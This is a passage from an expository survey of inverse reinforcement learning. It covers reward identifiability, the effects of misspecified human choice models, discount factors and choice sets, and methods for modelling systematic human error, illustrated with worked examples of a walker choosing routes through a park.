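*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes another approach, studying several experts who share one reward function but face different transition probabilities and discount rates. A shared reward is plausible for drivers on the same delivery job in different cities, but much less plausible for people rating chatbots. If the experts want different things, the equations will treat a difference in taste as information about the future.

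*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies how many environments an observer needs to infer a person's reward. It calls ambiguity about the reward "experimental" if observing the person in other environments can remove it, and treats the rest as a superficial matter of representation. If the observer can design any environment and watch the person act in it, the number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. At ε = 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 raises log(d/ε) by only half. Being able to design any environment is a strong assumption, and the paper also gives a greedy method for choosing from a limited set.

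### Fixing part of the reward in advance

Economists more often assume that they know the reward of one action in every state, as Kang and colleagues' method also requires. Call that action a₀. The formula for R then becomes an equation for v:

v(s) = R(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

Each state gives one equation and one unknown, and when γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Putting v back into the formula gives the reward of every other action. The same argument shows that knowing the average reward of some fixed policy in each state is also enough.

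Modellers usually set the reward of doing nothing to zero, which assumes that people value doing nothing equally in every state. Setting the reward for staying put to zero on both benches gives R′, which replaces the pleasure of sitting in the shade with a reward for entering it and a penalty for leaving it. Predictions from R′ are perfect at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 they give 52% where the true figure is 85%. Normalising an action's reward to zero is safe only if that reward is the same in every state, or if nobody plans to use the result under new conditions.

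### Restricting the form of the reward

The observer can also limit which reward functions to consider. The park examples did this by fixing the penalty for a step at 1 and leaving only w unknown. Shaping cannot turn one value of w into another, so the observer could in principle learn w exactly.

A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Actions then differ only in where they lead, and the soft Bellman equations give

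log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = βγ (E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, a′]).

If actions lead to enough different states, these equations determine V, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions, generalising the result behind Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial method.

The data can sometimes contradict this restriction. In the bench example, the restriction implies that someone should choose the shade equally often from either bench, since they compare the same two places each time. In the table, they choose it 62% of the time from the sun and 99% from the shade. The reward must therefore also depend on the action, and it does, because moving subtracts a point.

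A known deadline helps identify the reward too, if the reward stays the same throughout. Watching someone with different amounts of time left is a little like watching them in several environments. Cao and colleagues also give conditions for this case. In the last minute there is no future to consider, so choices depend only on immediate rewards. Under R, someone in the sun with one minute left moves 27% of the time, because moving loses a point and there is no time to enjoy the shade. Under R′, they move 73% of the time.

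### How quickly the identifiable part is learned

These results assume unlimited data and, in most cases, finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to general spaces, including continuous ones such as the joint angles of a robot arm. It also analyzes how much n demonstrations reveal about the reward when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ, and the task has a fixed length.

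The estimator behind maximum causal entropy methods picks the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of the best attainable total of return and entropy. This is the same as maximising the likelihood when transitions are deterministic, but the two can differ in a finite sample when transitions are random. Only the maximum causal entropy problem is then sure to remain convex, so that a search cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

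The main result is that the squared error in θ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the error itself takes four times as many. Unlike earlier guarantees for recovering θ, this guarantee does not require the demonstrations to cover every state. When transitions are deterministic and the choice model is right, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The guarantee also holds when the choice model is wrong, but the estimate then approaches the best-fitting θ, which may not reflect what the person wants.

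In this theorem, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour weight the error in each direction of θ by the curvature of the loss, which measures how much the fit worsens as θ moves that way. If a feature is the same on every route, such as passing through the park gate, the curvature in its direction is zero, so errors in its weight do not count. The theorem therefore guarantees fast learning only of what the data can identify.

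Some weights are formally identifiable but too hard to estimate in practice. In the park at β = 1, the curvature for w is the variance of the number of flower squares per walk. If w = 2, that variance is 0.38, and 100 walks determine w to within about 0.16 (one standard error). If w = 10, the walker almost never takes A, the variance is about 5 in 100 million, and the same precision would take some 700 million walks. An observer could not learn in a lifetime whether this walker's w is 10 or 12.

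## How far a wrong choice model misleads

The results so far on what choices reveal assume that the observer knows how the person chooses, but no observer does. Skalse and Abate note that researchers can tell human data apart from data generated by the standard choice models. An observer who uses one of these models therefore needs to know how much errors in that model distort the inferred reward.

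### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a choice model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let g be the function that people really follow, and f the function that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer learns the policy g(R) exactly, where R is the true reward, and looks for a reward R̂ that explains it:

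f(R̂) = g(R).

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every R̂ that solves this equation is equivalent to R. Three further conditions exclude odd cases: f and g must differ, f must lead to a reward equivalent to R when f is correct, and g must never produce a policy that is impossible under f.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

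Suppose a walker who doesn't mind flowers follows the crude 80/10/10 rule from the first example. An observer assumes the softmax rule with β = 1 and fits a separate reward to each route. Since log 8 is about 2.08, the observer infers that A is 2.08 points better than either B or C. The observer correctly identifies the best route, so the inference meets the weaker standard. But it fails the stricter one because it rates B and C equally, when B is 2 points better than C.

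The table gives the conditions that Skalse and Abate prove for the three standard models. Here π is the policy the person really follows, and β′ is any positive number.

| Assumed model | Right best policies if | Right order of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Never | Never |
| Softmax over Q\* | Every action has some probability, and argmax π(a \| s) = argmax Q\*(s, a) in every state | π(a \| s) ∝ exp(β′ Q\*(s, a)) |
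| Maximum causal entropy | π is the maximum causal entropy policy for some reward with the same best policies as R | π is the maximum causal entropy policy for R with entropy weight 1/β′ |

The optimality model makes no allowance for mistakes. If the person sometimes takes an action that isn't best, an observer using the model concludes that it is best.

Under the weaker standard, softmax over Q\* tolerates almost any pattern of errors, as long as people take the best action more often than any other. Under the stricter standard, it tolerates only a wrong β. If the true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, which puts all policies in the same order. The true β must be the same in every state, so a walker who is careful at the gate and careless on the lawn violates the condition. The observer must also be free to rescale the reward.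 In the park, the penalty for a step is fixed at 1, so a wrong β distorts w.

Assuming softmax over Q\* can go wrong even when people follow the maximum causal entropy model. In the example where hedges divide route B into ten paths, a walker who follows the soft equations and has w = 0 sets off along B 57% of the time and along A 42%. An observer who assumes softmax over Q\* will conclude that B is better than A by 0.3 points, although A is better by 2.

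### Measuring the error: the STARC distance

These theorems classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, so they can't separate a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distance is unsuitable for this because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing the order of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are very close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

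Their measure, the STARC distance, has three steps:

1. For each reward, consider every version that differs from it only by potential shaping or redistribution (the two changes that leave a softmax policy alone), and keep the smallest.
2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

A distance of 0 means the rewards order all policies the same way, and a distance of 1 means they order them in opposite ways. If someone switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the old one, the loss on the true reward is at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst policies. A matching lower bound shows that when the distance is large, some such switch causes a large loss.

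Suppose the walker chooses a route every morning, so that there is only one state and shaping just adds a constant. The smallest versions have an average of zero, so the returns of A, B and C become (2, 0, −2) if w = 0 and (−0.67, 1.33, −0.67) if w = 2. These are at right angles, so the distance between w = 0 and w = 2 is 0.71. The distance between w = 2 and w = 10 is 0.46, even though B is the best route under both. (Skalse and Abate say that perpendicular rewards have a distance of about 0.5, but under their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.)

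A choice model is ε-robust to a person if the inferred reward is always within a distance ε of that person's true one. Softmax over Q\* and maximum causal entropy are each ε-robust to exactly those people who behave as the model would predict for some reward within ε of their own.

### Small changes in behaviour, opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous choice model can guarantee an almost correct inferred reward when people behave almost as the model predicts. For any ε below 1 and any limit on the change in the policy, however small, some change within that limit leads to an inferred reward more than ε from the truth.

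An example with two routes shows why. A walker who prefers the left route by 0.04 points takes it 51% of the time at β = 1. If some small quirk lowers this to 49%, the observer infers a preference of 0.04 points for the right route. A change of 2 percentage points in the policy has reversed the inferred reward, putting it at a STARC distance of 1 from the true reward.

If the walker really is almost indifferent, this mistake does almost no harm. It is still a large error under the theorem because the STARC distance ignores scale. But a walker with β = 0.01 who prefers the left route by 4 points would also take it 51% of the time, and the mistake matters for that walker.

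Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can be a tiny preference plus a large constant that doesn't affect behaviour. The observer would have to know a minimum size for the part of the reward that does affect behaviour. Given that minimum and an upper limit on rewards, a small enough change in a softmax policy can produce only a small error. The theorem doesn't apply to a set of rewards restricted in this way.

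### The wrong discount factor

The discount factor is a more worrying source of error because observers usually have to guess it, and Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how strongly people discount vary widely. In a version of their three-state example set in the park, a walker can go straight to the exit, for a reward of 0, or visit the rose garden first. Walking to the garden gives a reward of −1, and walking from there to the exit gives 2. The walker's discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and the walker takes it 69% of the time at β = 1.

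The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and looks for rewards that make the detour worth 0.8. Many pairs of rewards fit perfectly.

| | Reward for reaching the garden | Reward for leaving it | Value of the detour at 0.95 | Value of the detour at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| First candidate | −1.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Second candidate | −94.2 | 100 | 0.8 | −4.2 |

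The second candidate differs from the first only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95. If someone later learns the walker's true discount factor and plans with it, the first candidate produces the right plan, but the second sends the walker straight to the exit.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, no choice model whose predictions are unaffected by reward shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. The result holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next, and it covers all three standard models.

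A system that consistently uses the wrong discount factor can still behave correctly. If the observer assumes softmax over Q\*, both candidates recommend the detour at 0.95, because the best action under the inferred reward is the one the walker takes most often. The error causes harm when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the inferred reward in a new task.

### The wrong transition probabilities

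The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about what people expect their actions to do. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid that may be slippery. Suppose a walker believes that the ground is icy, so that an attempt to go right is equally likely to end up right, up-right or down-right, and likewise in other directions. The observer assumes that people expect to go where they aim. Here are two possible rewards for each movement, with numbers chosen to fit their description:

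| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | +1 | +2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | +1 |

On ice, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, and trying to go left is worth −1, so the walker behaves identically under both. On firm ground, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left, so their STARC distance is 1. The observer sees the same policy in both cases and infers the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 from at least one of the two original rewards.

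These are worst-case results. A model can lose its guarantee because of a single pair of rewards, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, and those rewards may be implausible. Few people, for example, would want to move diagonally but hate moving straight. An observer who can safely exclude such rewards may avoid the problem. In the extreme case where only one step in the environment has a nonzero reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so assuming the wrong one may do no harm to the inferred best policies. However, it is hard to be sure that the true reward hasn't been excluded as well.

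### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they start with a discouraging result. They measure error in the choice model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's probability under the person's policy to its probability under the model. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

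Their negative result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed model, there is a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data, but whose reward is far from the one the observer infers. In the printed theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. That is impossible if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range, but the argument does support an error of about half the largest distance.

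In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). This person has a θ near 0 but an inexplicable preference for a tiny window of numbers close to 1, a billion times stronger than the model allows. The observer sees one choice, which falls in that window, and infers a θ near 1.

If the window is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, even though each number in it is more likely than any number outside it. The KL divergence is only about 0.01. The observer has therefore been extremely unlucky, and a few thousand choices would correct the error. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

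Their positive result is that, under two assumptions,

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(person's policy ‖ assumed policy)].

Here θ\* is the true parameter vector and θ̂ is the inferred one. The expectation on the right is over the states the person visits, with both policies evaluated at θ\*. The first assumption is that a single parameter vector fits best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least c.

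With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average of −log(probability) that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. L is never lower than the entropy of the person's choices, and at the true θ\* it exceeds that entropy by exactly the KL divergence. So L(θ\*) − L(θ̂) is at most the KL divergence. Because θ̂ minimises L, and L curves upwards at a rate of at least c, the same difference is at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². Therefore ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² is at most 2/c times the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues also assume that the person's policy is log-concave, but this proof needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, where the observer can check it.

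The bound is linear in the KL divergence, which for small errors grows with the square of the difference in choice probabilities. The error in θ itself is therefore roughly proportional to the error in the predicted probabilities.

How useful this bound is depends on c. In the park at β = 1, the curvature for w is the variance of the number of flower squares per walk, and c is its lowest value over the range of candidate w. If w is between 0 and 2, 2/c is about 5, but if w can be as high as 10, 2/c is about 37 million and the bound is almost useless.

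Log-concavity can also fail. Roughly, it requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also derive bounds for a wrong discount factor and wrong beliefs about transitions. With k actions, rewards of at most R_max, and discount factors γ₁ for the observer and γ₂ for the person, the KL divergence is at most

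2k R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but with four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, it is 80. A KL divergence that large would allow the model to give the person's usual action a probability of e⁻⁸⁰.

### What the experiments found

The experimental results are more encouraging than the constants. In three small grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who either underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. The only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal. As the bias grew, the error in the inferred reward grew no faster than the KL divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game in which the unknown was the landing pad's position and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or were still learning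 to fly.

They then collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people and treated it as the true human policy. For the observer's model, they mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as the human policy's share of the mixture grew.

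This is evidence that small errors in the model need not be catastrophic, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and the data could identify it. Mixing in the correct answer is also a very favourable way to improve a model, because a researcher who adds one bias and leaves out another may not move towards the truth so steadily. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues, who tested a wider range of biases in 2021, also found large errors under wrong models, and that these errors shrank as the models improved.

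### Why both sets of results hold

The two sets of results don't conflict, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's examples depend on. In the rose-garden example, suppose the observer already knows that leaving the garden has a reward of 2. With the wrong discount factor, the observer then infers a reward of −1.1 for reaching the garden instead of −1. This error of 0.1 is the error in the discount factor times 2. Without that knowledge, a reward of −94.2 for reaching the garden fits just as well, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

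The two papers also measure error differently. When the walker's choices shift from 51% to 49%, the inferred preference moves from 0.04 to −0.04. This change is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it gives the largest possible STARC distance.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and call strong log-concavity "rather opaque". Both criticisms are fair, but some problems come close to satisfying the assumptions, such as those where the reward has a few known features and a fixed scale, and the choices aren't too one-sided. In those problems, improving the choice model should improve the learned reward. This isn't guaranteed when the reward is a neural network that can assign any value to any step, so the pessimistic theorems are a better guide there.

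### Assuming the wrong options

A choice model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

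This can badly mislead an observer in the park. Suppose a walker with w = 2 has never noticed route B. A and C are equally good for this walker, who splits walks evenly between them. After ten walks along each, an observer who assumes β = 1 and that the walker considered all three routes favours w = 0 by 7 to 1. An observer who knows that the walker considered only A and C favours w = 2 by more than 300 billion to 1. More walks would make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer.

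Freedman and colleagues sort such mismatches by how the two choice sets overlap and by whether the person has access to the best option. They tested five kinds in four simulated grid worlds containing lava, with 24 cases of each kind. The simulated person always demonstrated the best trajectory in their own choice set. The loss in the table is how much less true reward the robot earned than it would have by assuming the correct choice set, so a negative loss means the mistake helped.

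| The robot's assumed choice set | Best option available to | Average loss | Effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Both | 0.04 | Too high |
| Adds options the person lacks | Both | −0.04 | Too low |
| Does both | Both | −0.001 | Too high |
| Adds options the person lacks | Robot's set only | 0.228 | Too low |
| Does both | Robot's set only | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

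The median loss was zero for every kind, so in a typical case the robot behaved no worse. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. With 24 cases and a standard deviation of 6.4, the standard error of that average is about 1.3, so it is only a rough estimate.

Those disasters happen when the person picks the better of two bad trajectories, but every other trajectory on the robot's list is better. The robot then infers that the person deliberately chose the worst option. In one case, it inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in lava.

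The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the two choice sets turns one kind of mismatch into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order. The errors cancel only on average, so this result doesn't protect an engineer who assumes one particular choice set.

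They suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes the harmless mismatches more likely and the disastrous one less likely. Their most realistic example shows the limits of this advice. The simulated person considers only trajectories that end at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The robot's assumed choice set also includes a trajectory that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, and adding this option led to a loss of 0.666. A larger set also contains more nearly identical options, which need a correction such as LESS.

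### Checking for a wrong model

The most common check is to fit the model to some of the choices and see how well it predicts the rest. This can expose a poor model, but it can't confirm that the learned reward is right. As Skalse and Abate point out, any policy that gives every action some probability is a softmax policy for some reward. So if every possible reward is allowed, a model with the wrong discount factor can predict new choices in the same environment perfectly.

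Predicting choices in a changed environment is a harder test. Suppose the path from the rose garden to the exit becomes one step longer, with no reward for the extra step. At the walker's true discount factor of 0.9, the detour is now worth 0.62, and the walker takes it 65% of the time. With the assumed discount factor of 0.95, the first candidate in the earlier table predicts 67%, while the second predicts 2%. The test therefore exposes the second candidate, whose error is harmful, but not the first, whose error is nearly harmless. It can still miss an error that the particular change doesn't affect, and people may choose differently in a new place for reasons unrelated to the reward.

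A more direct check is to give people a known reward, infer a reward from their choices and compare the two. Hong and colleagues' pilots and Knox and colleagues' delivery drivers both knew what they were supposed to achieve. The main weakness is that a model can pass this check with one reward and fail it with another. If a walker follows the 80/10/10 rule with w = 2, an observer who assumes the softmax rule at β = 1 infers that B is 2.08 points better than each of the other routes, which is close to the true figure of 2. With w = 0, the same observer wrongly infers that B and C are tied. People may also treat points in a game differently from things they care about, and they can't overlook an option when the instructions list them all.

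The earlier check of whether the best candidate could plausibly have produced the data can help here. For the walker who has never noticed B, the best-fitting w at β = 1 is 0.94, which predicts that 44% of walks will follow B. The probability of seeing none in 20 walks would then be about 1 in 100,000, so something is wrong. But the check works only because the observer can adjust nothing except w. If each route had its own reward, the observer could fit the data by giving B a very low one, and would conclude that the walker hates B.

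A choice outside the assumed set is an even clearer sign, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on some safe behaviour when it sees one. This sign never appears if the assumed set is too large, as it is here. There is also no sign in the earlier example, where the person's choices follow the square roots of the prizes' values, because the wrong rewards fit those choices exactly.

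Finally, the observer can repeat the inference under several plausible models and see whether the recommendation changes. With ten walks along A and ten along C, and only w = 0 and w = 2 as candidates, the observer would recommend A if they assume the walker considered all three routes, but B if they assume the walker considered only A and C. This comparison covers only the models that someone thought to try, but a disagreement between them can suggest a useful question. Here, the observer could ask the walker whether they know about route B.

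## Modelling and learning systematic human error

The smallest fix for a wrong choice model is to keep the softmax rule and estimate β from data. Researchers usually leave β out, which sets it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much the value of β matters.

### Estimating β

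Their method starts with a calibration phase. The researchers tell the person which reward to pursue, collect some feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. If the person picked option c from the choice set O, the quantity to maximise is

β R(c) − log Σ exp(β R(o)),

summed over the calibration choices. As with the weights in the maximum entropy method, the best β is the one at which the model's expected reward equals the average reward the person obtained. Suppose a walker agrees to cross the park as if w were 2, and 15 of 20 walks follow B. The model matches this when e^(2β) / (e^(2β) + 2) = 0.75, which gives β ≈ 0.90.

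Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. For emergency stops, they assume the person sees the robot's planned trajectory and chooses when to end it, picking time t with probability proportional to exp(β × the reward collected up to t).

Experiments in simulated grid worlds used five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards to fit β, then five more to infer an unknown reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better inferred rewards than β = 1, and did about as well as the true β.

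Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, as the park example illustrates. If a walker who doesn't mind flowers has a true β of 0.5, about one walk in three will follow B or C. After such a walk, an observer who knows β gives w = 2 a probability of 70%, but one who assumes β = 2 gives it 98%. If instead the walker has β = 2 and the observer assumes 0.5, the walker takes A 98% of the time, and three walks along A lower the observer's probability for w = 2 to 3%. This observer learns slowly but usually in the right direction.

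Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. The most useful is that if someone picks an option that is worse than the best one by some shortfall, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), which falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Rewards under which the mistaken choice was best are not penalised in this way. Another proposition is that a higher β makes the posterior more concentrated, but the proof covers only the extremes of β.

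The remaining proposition is that when the person never errs, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. This is wrong as stated, and the proof leaves out the normaliser. After someone with w = 2 walks along B, the softmax rule gives w = 10 a higher likelihood than w = 2 at any positive β. The simulations still support the advice to err on the low side when choosing β, but that advice isn't as safe as the proposition implies.

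#### Biased people, and the choice of question

A fitted β can also absorb some errors that are not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future too heavily, people who paid too much attention to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimists. The optimists misjudge the transition probabilities:

P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(τ [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]),

where a larger τ means more optimism and a negative τ means pessimism. At τ = 1, such a person would expect the earlier fair coin to land on +3 about 400 times as often as on −3, if the prize counts as the value of the next state. The 2008 maximum entropy formula distorts the coin in exactly the same way, so in that respect it describes an optimist.

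Fitting β improved on β = 1 for the first two biases but not for optimism. The best β for an optimist varied widely between rewards, so a value from calibration did not carry over to other rewards. At strong levels of optimism, no softmax policy came close to the behaviour under any reward. Even for the first two biases, an observer who knew the true bias usually did far better than one who fitted β. With a discount factor of 0.1, the softmax rule described the short-sighted people well and β was stable, but this did not guarantee that the observer would infer the right reward, because many different rewards fitted about equally well.

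β also affects which question a robot should ask. Bıyık and colleagues recommend starting with demonstrations, and Jeon and colleagues found the same order for people who never err. Ghosal and colleagues find that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback when β is high, but that comparisons are more informative when β is low, even if β is the same for both. A careless person choosing freely will often pick something that reveals little. Suppose the park had 98 routes like C. A walker with w = 0 and β = 0.5 would take one of them 91% of the time, and a walk along one would favour w = 2 by only 1.06 to 1. Asking the same walker to compare A with B shifts the odds by 2.7 to 1 whatever the answer.

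Underestimating β can therefore be harmful too. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for both asked for the wrong kind of feedback and learned a worse reward.

In the test with real people, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers fitted β on four rewards before inferring the fifth, and they deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, and it helped most when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. A study of seven people in a grid world is weak evidence, but its results agree in direction with the simulations. Fitting β this way also requires people to pursue a reward that the researcher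 has chosen, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues note that one could instead infer β and the unknown reward together.

### Errors that repeat

The softmax rule treats errors as independent, however carefully an observer estimates β, but people have habits and can repeat the same error. The observer of ten shady walks along C became so confident by treating each walk as independent evidence.

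Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential to whole policies instead of trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. A person has one policy and keeps it, so what they did earlier is evidence about what they will do next:

P(aₜ | history) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(π | history) dπ.

Under the maximum causal entropy policy, the history has no effect, and the prediction depends only on the current state.

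For example, suppose that every walker has a fixed route, and that β = 1 multiplies the return of a single walk. (J adds up all future walks, so the β in the formula would have to be smaller to match.) The probability that a walker's fixed route is C is then 0.11 if w = 2 and 0.016 if w = 0. Ten walks along C by the same walker favour w = 2 by 6.7 to 1, the same as one walk. With independent errors, they favoured it by nearly 200 million to 1. The observer of the shade-loving walker would still favour the wrong conclusion, but further evidence could easily change their mind.

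The formula also needs a starting weight for each policy before reward enters. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, with a parameter α that they set to 0.2. When α is small, most policies nearly always repeat the same action each time they reach a given state, so past actions predict future ones well.

#### The approximation and the tests

A policy assigns probabilities to every action in every state, so the space of policies is too large to search directly. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network f(s, z) that takes a state and a random vector z and outputs action probabilities. Each value of z gives a different policy. In a grid world where a person repeatedly picks apples and carries them round an obstacle, one component of z came to control the person's route to the tree, and another controlled the route back.

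Training maximises β × the expected return plus the entropy of the distribution over policies. This entropy cannot be computed directly, so a second network learns to distinguish the generated policies from ones drawn with the starting weights, and its scores are used to estimate the entropy. To predict a particular person, the observer infers which values of z fit their actions so far. A faster method simulates thousands of trajectories from different values of z and trains a sequence model on them to predict the next action.

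The main test used records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, a standard softmax policy predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchen. It needed no such recordings, but it did require knowing the reward.

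Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners for the game. When playing with a simulated human, partners trained with the new model scored better than those trained with the softmax policy. But giving a partner memory, which it needs to learn someone's habits, made little difference. The researchers suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train. It is also possible that practising with many different simulated people made the partners more robust, whether or not they learned anything about the one they were playing with.

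All these experiments tested prediction or collaboration with a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a model that predicts people better to also infer rewards better, but they leave testing this to future work. An experiment with learned error models shows that better prediction does not ensure better reward inference.

### Models of particular errors

An observer who knows what kind of mistake people make can put it into the choice model. Write b for the details of the bias, such as how steeply a person discounts the future or what they wrongly believe. The likelihood of a reward is then

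P(choices | R) = Σ P(b) P(choices | R, b),

where the sum runs over possible values of b. The observer can infer b and R together. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, credit Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) with methods of this kind for hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning.

Hyperbolic discounting explains why people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, some of them choose $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because one day's delay always reduces value by the same factor. In the usual hyperbolic formula, a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2, the $100 is initially worth about $14.30 and the $110 about $15.30, so the person prefers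 to wait. After 30 days, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 about $91.70, so the person takes the $100.

People also differ in whether they expect to give in to temptation. Shah and colleagues simulate both kinds of person on a grid with a large reward far away and a small one near the direct path. A "naive" person sets off for the large reward, gives in to the small one on the way and stays there. A "sophisticated" person expects to give in, so takes a longer and more dangerous path that avoids the small reward. An observer who assumes the softmax rule could conclude that the naive person likes the small reward best and that the sophisticated person dislikes it, even though both have the same reward function.

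An observer can handle false beliefs in the same way. If a walker takes A twice, this favours w = 0 by 66 to 1 at β = 1. If the observer allows a 10% chance that the walker wrongly believes B is flooded, and so chooses only between A and C, the odds fall to 22 to 1. Shah and colleagues model a more general error, in which an overconfident person believes that the most likely result of an action is even more likely than it is. Such a person walks close to danger, and an observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct will think they don't mind falling in.

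Attitudes to risk cause a similar confusion. A person who counts losses double values the earlier gamble, an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, at −4.5, and so tends to prefer a safe 0. An observer who assumes that people maximise the average, which is 0.5 for this gamble, will conclude from enough choices that the safe option is worth 5. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Majumdar and co-authors that models sensitivity to risk explicitly.

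Someone with limited planning looks only a certain number of steps ahead. In the earlier rose-garden example, reaching the garden has a reward of −1 and leaving it has a reward of 2. Someone who looks one step ahead counts only the −1, and at β = 1 goes straight to the exit 73% of the time. An observer who assumes full planning will infer that the whole detour is worth −1, when it is actually worth 0.8.

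All these models depend on choosing the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer instead that the student enjoys writing at night, which would imply that deleting the draft helps the student by giving them more to write.

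### When a known error helps

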